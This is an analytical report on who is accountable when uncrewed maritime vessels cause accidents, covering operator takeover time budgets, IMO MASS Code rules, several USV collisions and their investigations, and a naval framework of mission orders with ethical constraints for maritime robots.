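Lynch and colleagues analysed these decisions with the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976. In this model, information from the world activates a mental template built from experience. The template guides what a person does and where they look, which determines the information they get next. Here, air traffic control reported a touchdown, which fitted the template of a normal landing. Aircraft had also drifted at this airport before, so the drift did not seem alarming. Each new piece of information then appeared to confirm that the aircraft was down.

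The researchers built a second version of the cycle in which the pilots acted as they should have: they watched the landing display, noticed that "ground contact" had not appeared, and left the engine running. Comparing it with what happened explains why trained people made a decision that looks absurd afterwards. They had never practised this combination of events, and the simulator could not produce it. The simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft had 760 possible failures and alerts. The ground station was also more crowded than usual, and when somebody behind the pilots said "engine cut", they could not tell who it was.

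Lynch and colleagues accept that their findings apply only partly to ships. Ships are slower and move in two dimensions, so an operator will usually have more than six seconds, though a heavy ship also responds slowly, which uses up some of the extra time. Their findings about confusion apply well, because a ship's operator also depends on displays and can misjudge what the automation is doing. An operator might see a ferry on camera, fail to notice that her ship has already begun to turn away, and steer it back into the ferry's path.

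The evidence is one aircraft accident, which the researchers reconstructed from an official report with the help of four specialists. They knew how it ended, and they tested no ship operators. Thales UK, which supplies the Watchkeeper, helped fund the work, although the study criticises the aircraft's display. The study is good evidence that a takeover can cause an accident, but it does not show how often that would happen at sea.

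### A time budget for one encounter

Suppose an uncrewed vessel detects a boat 5,000 metres ahead and must stay at least 1,000 metres away from it. The distance between them can shrink by 4,000 metres before the vessel breaches that limit, which takes about 311 seconds at a closing speed of 25 knots (12.9 metres per second) and about 194 seconds at 40 knots.

In that time, the alert has to reach the operator, she has to recognise it, work out what is happening and decide what to do, and her command has to reach the vessel. A good satellite link might need 2 seconds in total to carry the alert and the command. The vessel then has to manoeuvre until it is no longer getting closer to the hazard. The calculation below assumes 120 seconds for the manoeuvre, but the real figure depends on the vessel and the encounter.

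For recognition and orientation, it uses 20 seconds, the lower limit from the inland experiments, if the operator is watching this vessel. If the operator is away from the console or absorbed in another ship, it uses 180 seconds, close to the captains' average. The slow link has a total delay of 30 seconds, the delay Kato tested.

| Operator and link | Link delay (s) | Recognise and orient (s) | Manoeuvre (s) | Time left at 25 knots (s) | Time left at 40 knots (s) |
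|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching this vessel, good link | 2 | 20 | 120 | 169 | 52 |
| Watching this vessel, slow link | 30 | 20 | 120 | 141 | 24 |
| Away or occupied, good link | 2 | 180 | 120 | 9 | −108 |
| Away or occupied, slow link | 30 | 180 | 120 | −19 | −136 |

The attentive operator takes over in time in every case, but only narrowly at 40 knots. The other operator has 9 seconds left in the best case and is too late in the rest. At 40 knots, she would be 18 seconds late even with a good link and a small, agile USV that needs only 30 seconds to manoeuvre.

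The 180-second figure is the most doubtful in the table. An operator who only has to turn to another screen should be quicker than a captain who has to get out of bed. But 180 seconds is an average, and nine of the 47 captains Wróbel and colleagues surveyed gave five minutes as their emergency time. At five minutes, the operator would be 111 seconds late even at 25 knots and with a good link.

The table's figures also hold only if the software raises the alert as soon as it detects the boat. If it takes 60 seconds to distinguish the boat from a wave, the attentive operator misses her limit by 8 seconds at 40 knots. An earlier warning would solve the problem, but it requires earlier detection. To give 12 minutes' notice of a head-on meeting, the threshold in Kato's simulator, a vessel would have to detect the boat about 9.3 kilometres away at 25 knots and 14.8 kilometres away at 40. Detection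 at those distances is realistic for a large ship that broadcasts its position, but far less so for a low wooden boat with no transmitter.

### What the MASS Code expects of operators

Paragraph 8.7.2 of the MASS Code is based on the premise that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. IMO therefore concludes that the crew and remote operators who manage the ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task". Under paragraph 8.7.4, they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control.

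Taken alone, paragraph 8.7.2 requires something people cannot reliably do. Nobody is fully prepared at every moment of an eight-hour watch, and a takeover always carries some risk. Paragraph 8.7.4 makes the requirement more reasonable by allowing for the time that even a prepared operator needs. It also puts part of the burden on the company and the designers, since an operator cannot have ample time if the alert comes too late.

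The Code does not specify how many seconds are ample. In the example, 169 seconds at 25 knots is probably ample, and 9 seconds plainly isn't. The 52 seconds at 40 knots are harder to judge, because a single misunderstanding could use them up. IMO could hardly have set one number for both a harbour tug and an ocean-going tanker, but a company can calculate the figure for its own ship. A flag state would be sensible to ask for that calculation before accepting that an operator can take over.

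IMO also wants the override for an autonomous navigation system to be simple and to allow operators to take control "immediately". This requirement applies to the equipment, so a test showing that the override takes one second doesn't measure how long the operator needs to understand the situation she has taken over.

### One operator, several ships

An operator has less time to take over when she is responsible for more than one ship. Suppose each ship needs her full attention for five minutes in every hour, at random times. With two ships, there is about an 8% chance that she will be busy with one when the other needs her. With three ships the chance is about 16%, and with six about 35%. These figures assume that problems on different ships are unrelated, which is optimistic. Fog can affect a whole fleet in the same strait, and a satellite outage like the one that hit the US Navy's boats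 can cut off many vessels at once.

Operators are moving towards having one centre or crew supervise several vessels. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, a Norwegian remote centre has supervised three ships at the same time, including the container ship Yara Birkeland. Navies are also interested. In a simulation at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, 12 naval professionals operated a frigate accompanied by four uncrewed surface vessels. Neither case shows that one person can safely supervise three or four vessels, because a centre or a frigate can have several people on watch.

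The MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator and deals with the problem through approvals instead. Under paragraph 6.4.2, the company should repeat the affected part of its risk assessment if a change alters the concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship will operate. The flag state can decide how much work this requires. When a centre adds a second ship, IMO says only that a review of the original approval "may be necessary".

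"May" seems too weak here. If the same people will supervise both ships, adding the second changes the most important number in the time budget, and Veitch and colleagues found that performance was worse with three vessels than with one. They did not test two, so the effect of one extra ship may be small, which is a reason to measure it at the centre concerned. A review would matter much less if the second ship came with its own operators and consoles.

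Paragraph 5.9.4 calls for a joint watchkeeping plan when a centre has several ships. This is valuable because the same operator can be counted in more than one ship's manning document. If two ships each require two operators on watch and the centre employs three per shift, each document may look satisfactory. Only a joint plan would show that one operator is on both watches at once.

Whether a remote supervision plan works depends on the conditions it is designed for. IMO says that flag states should consider emergencies and fallback states, as well as normal operation, when they determine safe manning. This is the right approach, because almost any ratio of operators to ships looks adequate on a quiet night. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, designed an exercise in which an uncrewed river ferry had a person overboard, a fire,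 an evacuation and a lost link. An operator dealing with even two of these would have to hand over any other ship she was watching.

That requires a qualified colleague who is free. Unless she has already been following the ship, she starts without knowing the situation and belongs in one of the lower two rows of the time budget.

### What nominal supervision can support

Supervision is nominal when someone is listed as a ship's supervisor but is not following the ship closely enough to step in quickly. This can be adequate for decisions that can wait. An operator with six ships in open ocean can safely take ten minutes to understand a problem before deciding whether a ship with a failing engine should turn back, or whether one should go around a storm that will arrive tomorrow.

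In the example, the occupied operator would have taken over 108 seconds too late at 40 knots, so she cannot be said to have controlled the close encounter. Naming her as supervisor or master means that she has to explain what happened, but it does not give her enough time to intervene.

Whether an operator had time to act should be judged by what an attentive person in her position could have done. Otherwise, a company could object, an operator who left to get coffee could say that she had no time. At 40 knots with a good link, an attentive operator would have had 52 seconds to spare. It is fair to blame the operator if she left her console without permission, because she gave up control that she had. But if she was fighting a fire on a second ship that the company had assigned to her, the company took that control away through its staffing decision.

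If the software needs 60 seconds to recognise the boat, even the attentive operator is too late, and nobody at a console controls the outcome. The people who approved the sensors, the route and the speed had some control earlier. Reducing the closing speed from 40 knots to 25 would give the operator another 117 seconds.

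## Why is it hard to say who is accountable after an accident?

To judge whether a supervisor could have prevented an accident, investigators need to know what the vessel detected, what it sent ashore, and what the supervisor saw and did. They often cannot find this out. Even when they can, their job is usually to prevent future accidents rather than decide who is accountable.

Public investigations of accidents involving maritime robots are also scarce. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on one collision in October 2026. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has investigated another but has not yet published its final report. Most other accounts come from journalists or anonymous reports.

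### A research boat on Lake Erie

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motor yacht doing about 20 knots ran over a USV off Monroe, Michigan. The USV, a SeaTrac SP-48 less than five metres long, was collecting water samples for NOAA. The yacht heeled sharply, and its operator fell to the deck and suffered minor injuries. The USV, worth about $186,000, was beyond repair.

A pilot was supervising the USV from his home, with its navigation cameras and video recording turned off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. He had put it in "adapted hold" mode, which returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. The USV could not assess or avoid other traffic. Schuler (2026) reports in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the NTSB considered the pilot's monitoring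 passive and insufficient, and concluded that the USV was in effect operating without a proper lookout.

The yacht's operator also had little chance of seeing the USV. About a foot of its hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves, and it could not sound a warning. An AIS receiver, which picks up the identity and position that vessels broadcast, would have shown the USV, but the yacht had none. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, adds that the yacht's radar mast was folded down and that its operator was not monitoring the radio or a chartplotter. None of this broke the rules for a boat of that size. Since the yacht was not broadcasting its position and the USV was not sending pictures, the USV's pilot apparently had no way of noticing the yacht.

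A rough calculation suggests how much time the cameras might have given a pilot to react. At 20 knots, the yacht needed 97 seconds to cover its last 1,000 metres. If a pilot watching live video had spotted it at that distance and taken 22 seconds to understand the danger and send a command, 75 seconds would have remained. Even at 2 knots, the USV could have moved about 77 metres in that time, far more than the yacht's width. But a camera that close to the water might not have shown the yacht so early, so the calculation shows only that control may have been possible.

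The NTSB made three recommendations to NOAA, two to the Coast Guard and one to the manufacturer. In one, it asked NOAA to match its monitoring to each vessel's "actual level of autonomy" and to where and how the vessel operates, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). The Coast Guard had no specific standards for the visibility or collision avoidance of uncrewed surface vessels. Swanson reports that the Coast Guard had been drafting policies since 2020 and 2021 and had still not published them.

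The three organisations therefore have to consider public criticism of their decisions, but the NTSB cannot force them to act. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so anyone claiming for the yacht would have to prove the case with other evidence. That evidence was still incomplete two days after the collision, when the Coast Guard was asking for details of how the USV operated, what lights it had and how it avoided collisions, according to an incident notice from NOAA (2024).

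### A survey boat in a North Sea wind farm

At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend was taking workers to a wind turbine off Felixstowe when it collided with X18, a 4.58-metre USV conducting an underwater survey. None of the six people aboard Iceni Legend was hurt, and the vessel returned to port with water entering its damaged bow. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck.

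According to the MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), investigators have examined the weather, the regulations and the ability of the two vessels to see and communicate with each other. Their draft report still has to go through a 30-day consultation. The MAIB has not yet reported who was monitoring X18, what that person could see or whether anyone ashore tried to prevent the collision.

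The final accident report will not settle who should pay or face punishment. By law, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch investigates only to prevent future accidents, and it may apportion blame only as far as that purpose requires. Its reports are inadmissible in liability proceedings unless a court or the Chief Inspector decides otherwise. This encourages witnesses to speak openly, but a court, regulator or employer that wants to hold someone to account may have to gather the evidence again.

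CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a very similar accident. CHIRP is a British programme that publishes confidential safety reports without identifying those involved, so it is unclear whether this is the same collision. The crewed vessel was heading into bright reflected sunlight and its crew did not see the USV, which sank immediately after the collision. CHIRP named the crew's loss of situational awareness as the primary cause and suggested that complacency and time pressure contributed. It accepted that the USV was hard to see and urged regulators and managers to do more, but it did not discuss whether anyone ashore was keeping a lookout for the USV.

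On Lake Erie, investigators attributed a similar collision mainly to how visible the USV was and how it was monitored. The facts may justify the different conclusions, since professional crews should use radar and AIS. But an account that starts with the people on the crewed vessel can easily leave out the person supervising the USV.

### Accidents without a public investigation

Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California the previous month, and another hit it at speed while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* used video of the collision to identify the stalled boat as probably a Saronic model and the other as probably a BlackSea Technologies model.

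On 23 June 2025, in an earlier test, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water but was rescued. The Maritime Executive reports that someone had sent "an inadvertent command". The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also mentions software failures, including a communication breakdown between the boat's systems and the external autonomy software.

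"Inadvertent command" makes the accident sound like one person's mistake. A better investigation would also examine why a mistaken command could start the engines of a boat under tow, who had approved the tow with the controls active, and whether the sender could see the boat's state. The public accounts, which rely on videos and people familiar with the programme, do not establish who was in charge of the boat.

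SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes a survey USV that capsized in busy water on its way home. Its marine team had warned of worsening weather, but the mission was extended beyond the vessel's planned limits because of commercial pressure. Somebody evidently knew of the danger, and somebody could have ended the mission. Because the report is confidential, the public cannot find out who extended it or whether that person had to answer for the decision.

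These cases cannot show how often maritime robots have accidents, because investigators are more likely to examine a collision with a crewed boat than the loss of a lone AUV, and journalists learn of naval failures only when someone discloses them. Both official investigations concern USVs less than five metres long, so little can be inferred from them about an uncrewed cargo ship. The Lake Erie USV had no software for avoiding collisions, so nobody had to explain a puzzling decision by a machine. A fairly ordinary mixture of poor visibility, weak monitoring and missing standards made accountability difficult there.

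### A hypothetical collision at night

In this invented case, a 12-metre USV is surveying a cable route 20 nautical miles offshore. At 02:10 its satellite link fails. As its orders require, it heads for a holding point at 6 knots to wait for the link to return. Twenty minutes later, it strikes a wooden fishing boat whose crew are hauling in nets. A deckhand breaks his leg and the USV sinks.

It can be hard to say who is accountable because several people and companies may have contributed to the accident. In a hypothetical case, a mission planner wrote the robot's orders a week before the accident, and the master approved them. A remote operator was following the survey until the link failed. The owner had bought the navigation software from one company and the satellite service from another.

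| Who | Could decide | Could foresee | Could prevent | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planner | The route, the holding point and the response to a lost link | Fishing boats near the holding point, from charts and fishing data | The run through the fishing ground, by choosing another point | Each saved version of the plan and the data used for it |
| Master | Whether to approve the plan and survey at night | A lost link, if told of earlier failures | The mission, or this way of carrying it out | The signed approval, briefing notes and messages received |
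| Remote operator | Course and speed until 02:10, and whom to warn afterwards | A close encounter, if the fishing boat was on her screen | The collision before 02:10, and perhaps later through a coastguard warning | Console log, screen recording and call records |
| Owner | Staffing, sensors and whether to buy a second link | Further link failures, from maintenance reports | Dependence on one link | Budgets, emails, fault history and risk assessment |
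| Software supplier | How the USV detects and avoids small boats | Missed wooden hulls, from its own tests | A missed detection, by correcting the software or warning the owner | Test results, software version and the USV's sensor and decision log |
| Communications supplier | Network capacity and maintenance times | A planned outage, but probably not a sudden fault | Surprise, by giving notice | Network logs, maintenance notices and the service contract |

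In *Accountability in an autonomous era* (Andrews, 2024), Neil Salter, who chairs a professional group on autonomous ships, argues that investigators will keep asking the parties what information they had and what they did with it. These are good questions for all six parties, but the answers are stored on different computers, in several companies and perhaps in different countries. Each company also has a commercial interest in which records it hands over first.

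The answers also depend on one another. The planner might say she relied on the software to avoid boats near the holding point. The supplier might reply that it told the owner not to rely on the software for small wooden boats at night. The owner might then say it passed the warning to the master. An investigator would need the message, its date, and evidence that the master received it before approving the plan.

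A different order would not obviously have been safer. If the planner had told the USV to stop when it lost its link, it would have avoided the fishing boat, but another vessel could have hit it while it sat in the dark. The yacht on Lake Erie struck a USV that was holding its position. To criticise the planner fairly, an investigator would have to compare the alternatives using what the planner knew a week before the collision.

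Ross Macfarlane, of the training organisation MASSPeople, suggests to Andrews that shipping could borrow aviation's "accountable manager", a person who answers to regulators for an operation wherever an incident happens. The regulator could then demand all the company's records from one person, although suppliers would still hold their own records.

### No control, no knowledge or no evidence

The same collision could result from three different failures, and the fisherman might hear "nobody can be held responsible" in all of them.

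In one version of the accident, nobody had effective control. The link failed without warning, and the planner had chosen a holding point that fishing boats rarely visited. The software had passed demanding tests, but the wooden boat had no lights or transmitter, and the USV detected it too late. After 02:10, the operator could only ask the coastguard to warn vessels in the area. Perhaps nobody was to blame in this version, but only if the earlier decisions prove sound when examined. Nobody seems to have had effective control at the moment of the Lake Erie collision either, but people had chosen the hold mode, the location and the level of monitoring.

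People can lack control even when they are close by. In CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV)*, a USV and its support vessel left a fuelling jetty as many yachts were entering the harbour, and neither vessel had room to manoeuvre safely. Leaving at a quieter time might have helped, but better monitoring during the near miss would not have helped much.

In another version of the accident, nobody had all the information they needed. The communications supplier knew that it would shut down part of its network at 02:00 for maintenance. The planner knew that boats fished near the holding point on some nights, and the software supplier knew that its system often missed wooden hulls. Nobody put these facts together, and investigators should ask whose duty it was to do so. Usually it would be the owner's, because the owner has a contract with both suppliers.

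In the last version, the operator had both control and knowledge, but the evidence is missing. At 02:05 she saw a faint radar echo near the holding point and decided to ignore it. She could have changed the holding point in less than a minute. Her console did not save what was on the screen, and the USV's radar record is on the seabed. She is at least partly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap, but nobody can prove that she is to blame.

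Each failure needs a different remedy. Better records would not have given anyone control in the first version, and the companies in the second would still not have shared what they knew if there had been another communications link. But without evidence, investigators may not be able to tell which failure occurred. A company that made a bad decision can then claim that the accident was unforeseeable, and without records, this is hard to disprove.

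Where liability depends on fault, missing evidence can also prevent the fisherman from getting compensation. If a party destroys relevant records, courts in many countries may infer that the records would have hurt its case. That inference is harder to draw when a company never made any records. Without a duty to record, the company with the poorest records may therefore be the hardest to hold liable.

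Evidence can also be missing after accidents on crewed ships. In October 2023 the cargo ship Verity sank after a collision in the North Sea, and five of its crew died. Verity had no voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box. The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision* (2026) reports that the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch still called the accident "wholly avoidable" and criticised both crews. Investigators can sometimes reach a firm conclusion from incomplete evidence, but an uncrewed vessel has no crew who can describe what happened on board.

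### Why a sunken AUV takes its log with it

An AUV normally stores its detailed log on a computer inside its hull because it cannot send that much data through the water. If it records 200 readings a second from its motors, battery and navigation sensors, at 32 bits each, it produces 6,400 bits per second. An acoustic link that carries 1,000 bits per second would need 6.4 days of continuous transmission to send one day's log, even without sonar images.

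Operators receive at most short status messages during a mission and collect the full log when the autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) returns. If it floods or becomes trapped, they lose the log along with the vehicle, and with it the best explanation of what happened. When the AUV Ran disappeared under Antarctic ice in 2024, whatever it had recorded since its last contact was lost too. Its operators may know where it was supposed to go, but not whether a leak, a navigation error or an obstacle stopped it.

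Searchers can sometimes recover a log from very deep water. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, they took almost two years to retrieve its flight recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres. Those recorders were built to survive a crash, and governments and companies had strong reasons to pay for the search because 228 people had died. An institute that loses a research AUV may have neither a protected recorder nor the money to search for the vehicle.

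Evidence from a USV is usually easier to preserve than evidence from an AUV, because a USV can send data ashore by radio or satellite while it operates. The loss of X18 therefore may not have destroyed all the evidence about its movements. But a USV that loses its link is much like an AUV, because it can no longer send data ashore. In the hypothetical collision, the centre has complete records up to 02:10 but none from the 20 minutes in which the USV approached the fishing boat. On Lake Erie, people recovered the vessel, but its video recording had been off.

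### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human operator can take the blame for the failure of a complex automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

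Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Operators reasonably took this to mean the valve was closed, and investigators later put much of the blame on their mistakes. She also discusses the Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots abruptly had to fly the aircraft themselves with unreliable speed readings. The pilots made serious errors, but because of the automation, they had had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

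In the hypothetical collision, the remote operator is the obvious person to blame. She was on duty, her name is on the watch list and she was the last person to control the USV. More evidence probably survives about her than about anyone else. Her calls and commands are stored on a server ashore, whereas the record of the software's decisions is on the seabed and the owner's reasons for refusing a second link may never have been written down. An investigator could find ten small mistakes in her watch and none in the design of the USV because only her watch left a record.

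The Lake Erie investigation shows that investigators can look beyond the person supervising the boat. The NTSB criticised the pilot's passive monitoring but addressed its recommendations to organisations, including the manufacturer, which had designed a boat that other people could barely see. If the NTSB had considered only the pilot's monitoring, it would have missed NOAA's decision to operate the boat among fast recreational traffic and the lack of Coast Guard standards.

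### The Uber test car, and supervisors who are negligent

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. Uber kept the car's original emergency braking system off whenever its own software was driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

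The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over when needed. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family. Only the person nearest to the accident faced a criminal charge, which makes this a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

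But supervisors can also be negligent, and Vasquez's case is a good example. Records showed a television programme streaming on her phone, although she disputed that she was watching it, and video showed her repeatedly looking down. She had a direct view of the road and a working brake, and her job was mainly to pay attention. Police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as its probable cause. It would be wrong to excuse her just because Uber's system was poorly designed.

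The NTSB also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about operators' tendency to become complacent. Those findings are compatible with the finding about Vasquez. If a company knows that people supervising reliable automation lose concentration and does nothing about it, both the company and an operator who watches television are careless.

A remote operator who watches a film while her ship approaches a ferry deserves blame on the same basis, provided that her link and displays work and she has time to act. That basis does not apply to the operator whose link failed at 02:10, because she could not intervene for the next 20 minutes. The Lake Erie pilot's case falls between the two. If he turned off the cameras against instructions, he gave up a view he should have had. If keeping them off was NOAA's normal practice in hold mode, much more of the blame belongs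 to the people who approved it.

Prosecutors may still find it easier to pursue the operator. A camera in the Uber car filmed Vasquez's face before the crash, which made her inattention far easier to prove than recklessness in a series of company decisions about braking, software and staffing.

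## How can mission orders keep a commander responsible without live supervision?

A commander who cannot watch a robot can still decide before launch what it should do in each situation she expects. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018) propose in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* that people control maritime robots this way, using precise mission orders and explicit limits, even when communications are intermittent. The commander could then answer for the robot's actions if she understands its orders, the robot executes them unchanged, and they contain only tasks that people already trust it to perform.

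The method is good at showing what a robot will do next if its own reports are correct, but it does much less to ensure that they are. The researchers' accounts of their sea trials do not include the part of the method that enforces ethical limits.

### What the orders must be like

The proposal comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2017) gives the aim as maintaining "full human responsibility" when operators oversee robots less closely. Brutzman, Blais, Davis and McGhee set three requirements:

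- Semantic correctness: the operator fully understands the orders. She can satisfy herself that the robot will go from one task to the next as she intends, in all foreseeable circumstances.
- Consistent clarity: the robot executes the orders that the operator approved. Nothing can change their meaning between approval and execution.
- Executable composition: the orders consist entirely of behaviours that people trust this particular vehicle to carry out. The vehicle must also recognise when it cannot complete a task and when it is about to break a limit.

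Suppose a pilot understands and approves an order to search an area while staying below 20 metres, but the engineer who turns the order into code types 2 instead of 20. The robot then receives a different order from the one the pilot approved. Consistent clarity is meant to prevent this.

The researchers try to meet the requirement with the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a format that both people and software can read. It has a small vocabulary of goals, such as Search, Patrol and Rendezvous. A Search goal sets the area's boundaries, the depth range and the required probability of finding a target, and the vehicle's software plans the route.

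Readable orders help only if an operator reads and approves the orders themselves, because a summary can be wrong. In a draft example of a search goal, the description gives a depth range of 25 to 50 metres, but the AVCL orders beside it set the maximum at 75 metres, and a vehicle would follow the orders.

### Three levels of control

The orders run on a software design called the Rational Behavior Model, which the group introduced in 1993 and patterned on the command of a crewed submarine. It has three levels:

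- The strategic level corresponds to the commanding officer. It chooses the next goal, such as searching an area or returning to base.
- The tactical level corresponds to the officers on watch. It turns a goal into behaviour, for instance by planning a search pattern or avoiding an obstacle.
- The execution level corresponds to the sailors at the controls. It moves the rudders and diving planes and runs the propellers in real time.

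The strategic level has no map and does not track continuous time. It orders a goal, waits for the reply, and uses it to choose the next goal. As Brutzman and colleagues explain, the tactical level maintains the robot's picture of its surroundings, so it is the first to detect that a limit is at risk of being broken.

This division makes the commander's task manageable because she has to understand only a handful of choices between goals, much as an admiral reviews a submarine's orders without checking every steering decision. But she relies on other people for everything below the strategic level.

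### The search-and-sample mission

The group's standard example is a mission for an underwater vehicle with five goals:

1. Search Area A. If the search succeeds, go to Goal 2. If it fails, go to Goal 3.
2. Take an environmental sample in Area A. If the vehicle obtains one, go to Goal 3. If not, go to Goal 5.
3. Search Area B, then go to Goal 4 whatever the result.
4. Meet a second vehicle in Area C, then go to Goal 5 whatever the result.
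5. Return to the recovery position. If the vehicle arrives, the mission is complete. If not, it aborts the mission.

A person can count every possible sequence of outcomes in this mission by working backwards from Goal 5, which has 2 outcomes. Goal 4 also has 2, each followed by Goal 5, which makes 4 sequences, and Goal 3 doubles that to 8. After Goal 2, success leads to the 8 sequences that start at Goal 3 and failure leads to the 2 that start at Goal 5, making 10. After Goal 1, success leads to those 10 and failure leads to the 8 that start at Goal 3, so the whole mission has 18 sequences.

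An operator can rehearse all 18 sequences at a desk. The software presents a goal, she types "success" or "failure", and the software shows what the vehicle would do next. Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012) did this in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*. Their version did not ask for the results of Goals 3 and 4, so it had only six sequences.

The software followed the orders, but the rehearsal made the researchers doubt the orders. They asked why the vehicle should go home if it could not get a sample in Area A, when it could try Area B, and why it should carry on after getting a sample if that was the purpose. They concluded that only a higher authority could answer these questions. This is probably the best argument for rehearsal, since it led people to question a decision they had all accepted on paper before the vehicle was launched.

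### Six constraints

Nothing in the five goals tells the vehicle to keep away from other people. The researchers add this through ethical constraints, conditions that the vehicle must monitor and must not violate while it pursues a goal. Their example has six:

| Constraint | Goals it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep navigational accuracy within acceptable limits | All |
| 2. Keep all safety equipment fully functional | All |
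| 3. Keep all mission systems operational | 1 to 3 |
| 4. Stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes, or at least 20 metres deep | 1 to 4 |
| 5. Be able to detect vessels on the surface within 5,000 metres | All |
| 6. Stay at least 1,000 metres from any surface vessel detected | 1 to 4 |

The range of the sixth constraint comes from *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles* (Davis, Brutzman and colleagues, 2016), which uses a slightly longer list. Several of these conditions look more like ordinary safety rules than ethics, which fits the researchers' modest sense of "ethical".

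In 2013 the group treated a constraint violation as a failed task. This ends the task, but it can send the vehicle to the wrong place next. If the vehicle searches Area A and finds nothing, going on to Area B makes sense. If it has to leave Area A because fishing boats are arriving, and the same fleet works in Area B, the commander may want it to skip Area B as well. When success and failure are the only outcomes, both cases count as failure, so she cannot give different orders for them.

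The later version gives each goal a third outcome, an impending constraint violation. The vehicle has to recognise the violation in advance, because if it reports a breach only afterwards, it has already broken its orders. Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 1,000 metres from a boat that is approaching, and the distance between them shrinks by 6.5 metres every second. If the vehicle needs 60 seconds to turn away, the distance falls by 390 metres during the turn, so the vehicle must end the goal when the boat is at least 1,390 metres away.

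With the third outcome, the orders become a table with 15 entries:

| Current goal | After success | After failure | After an impending violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Take a sample | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Unclear (assumed: Goal 5) |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Unclear (assumed: Goal 5) |
| 4. Meet second vehicle | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
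| 5. Return | Complete | Abort | Abort |

The researchers' test logs include the third branch for Goals 1, 4 and 5, but no violation during Goal 2 or 3. If violations during Goals 2 and 3 both lead to Goal 5, the same backward count gives 57 complete sequences. If they instead end the mission or send the vehicle to a different later goal, the count would be between 51 and 93. An operator could still rehearse even 93 sequences in a day.

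But the number of sequences grows quickly with longer missions. Ten goals in a row with three outcomes each would have 59,049 sequences if the vehicle always continued to the next goal. The researchers therefore want the strategic level to stay small enough for a person to test completely. For a longer mission, an operator could at least check each entry in the table, since ten goals would have only 30 entries. She would be less likely, however, to notice if a series of individually sensible choices took the vehicle somewhere absurd.

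Mission orders also have to give each outcome a fixed meaning. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) allows the third outcome to mean that a task has run out of time or that the vehicle cannot tell whether it succeeded. Elsewhere the group counts running out of time as a failure. In the example, a search of Area A that took too long would send the vehicle to the rendezvous under one definition and to Area B under the other. An operator who rehearsed with the wrong definition would be surprised by where the vehicle went, even though it followed its orders exactly.

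### The mission execution automaton

The researchers give this scheme a mathematical definition, which they call a mission execution automaton:

M = (Q, Γi, Γr, b, δ, γ, q0, F)

In the example, the symbols mean:

- Q is the finite set of states. There are seven: the five goals, "mission complete" and "mission abort".
- Γi is the set of commands that the strategic level can send to the tactical level, such as "search Area A".
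- Γr is the set of possible replies: success, failure and constraint.
- b is a blank command in Γi. It starts no behaviour, so no reply comes back and the automaton stops where it is.
- δ is the transition function, which takes the current goal and the reply and gives the next state. The 15 entries in the table above are δ written out in full. For instance, δ(Goal 1, failure) = Goal 3.
- γ is the function that gives the command for each state. For instance, γ(Goal 3) is "search Area B".
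- q0 is the initial state, Goal 1.
- F is the set of final states, "mission complete" and "mission abort". The function δ does not apply to these, because the mission is over.

Adding a set C and a function τ makes the constraints explicit. Here, C contains the six constraints, and τ gives the ones that apply in each state. τ gives all six for Goal 1, but only Constraints 1, 2 and 5 for Goal 5. The commands then have to specify which constraints the tactical level should monitor as well as which behaviour it should start.

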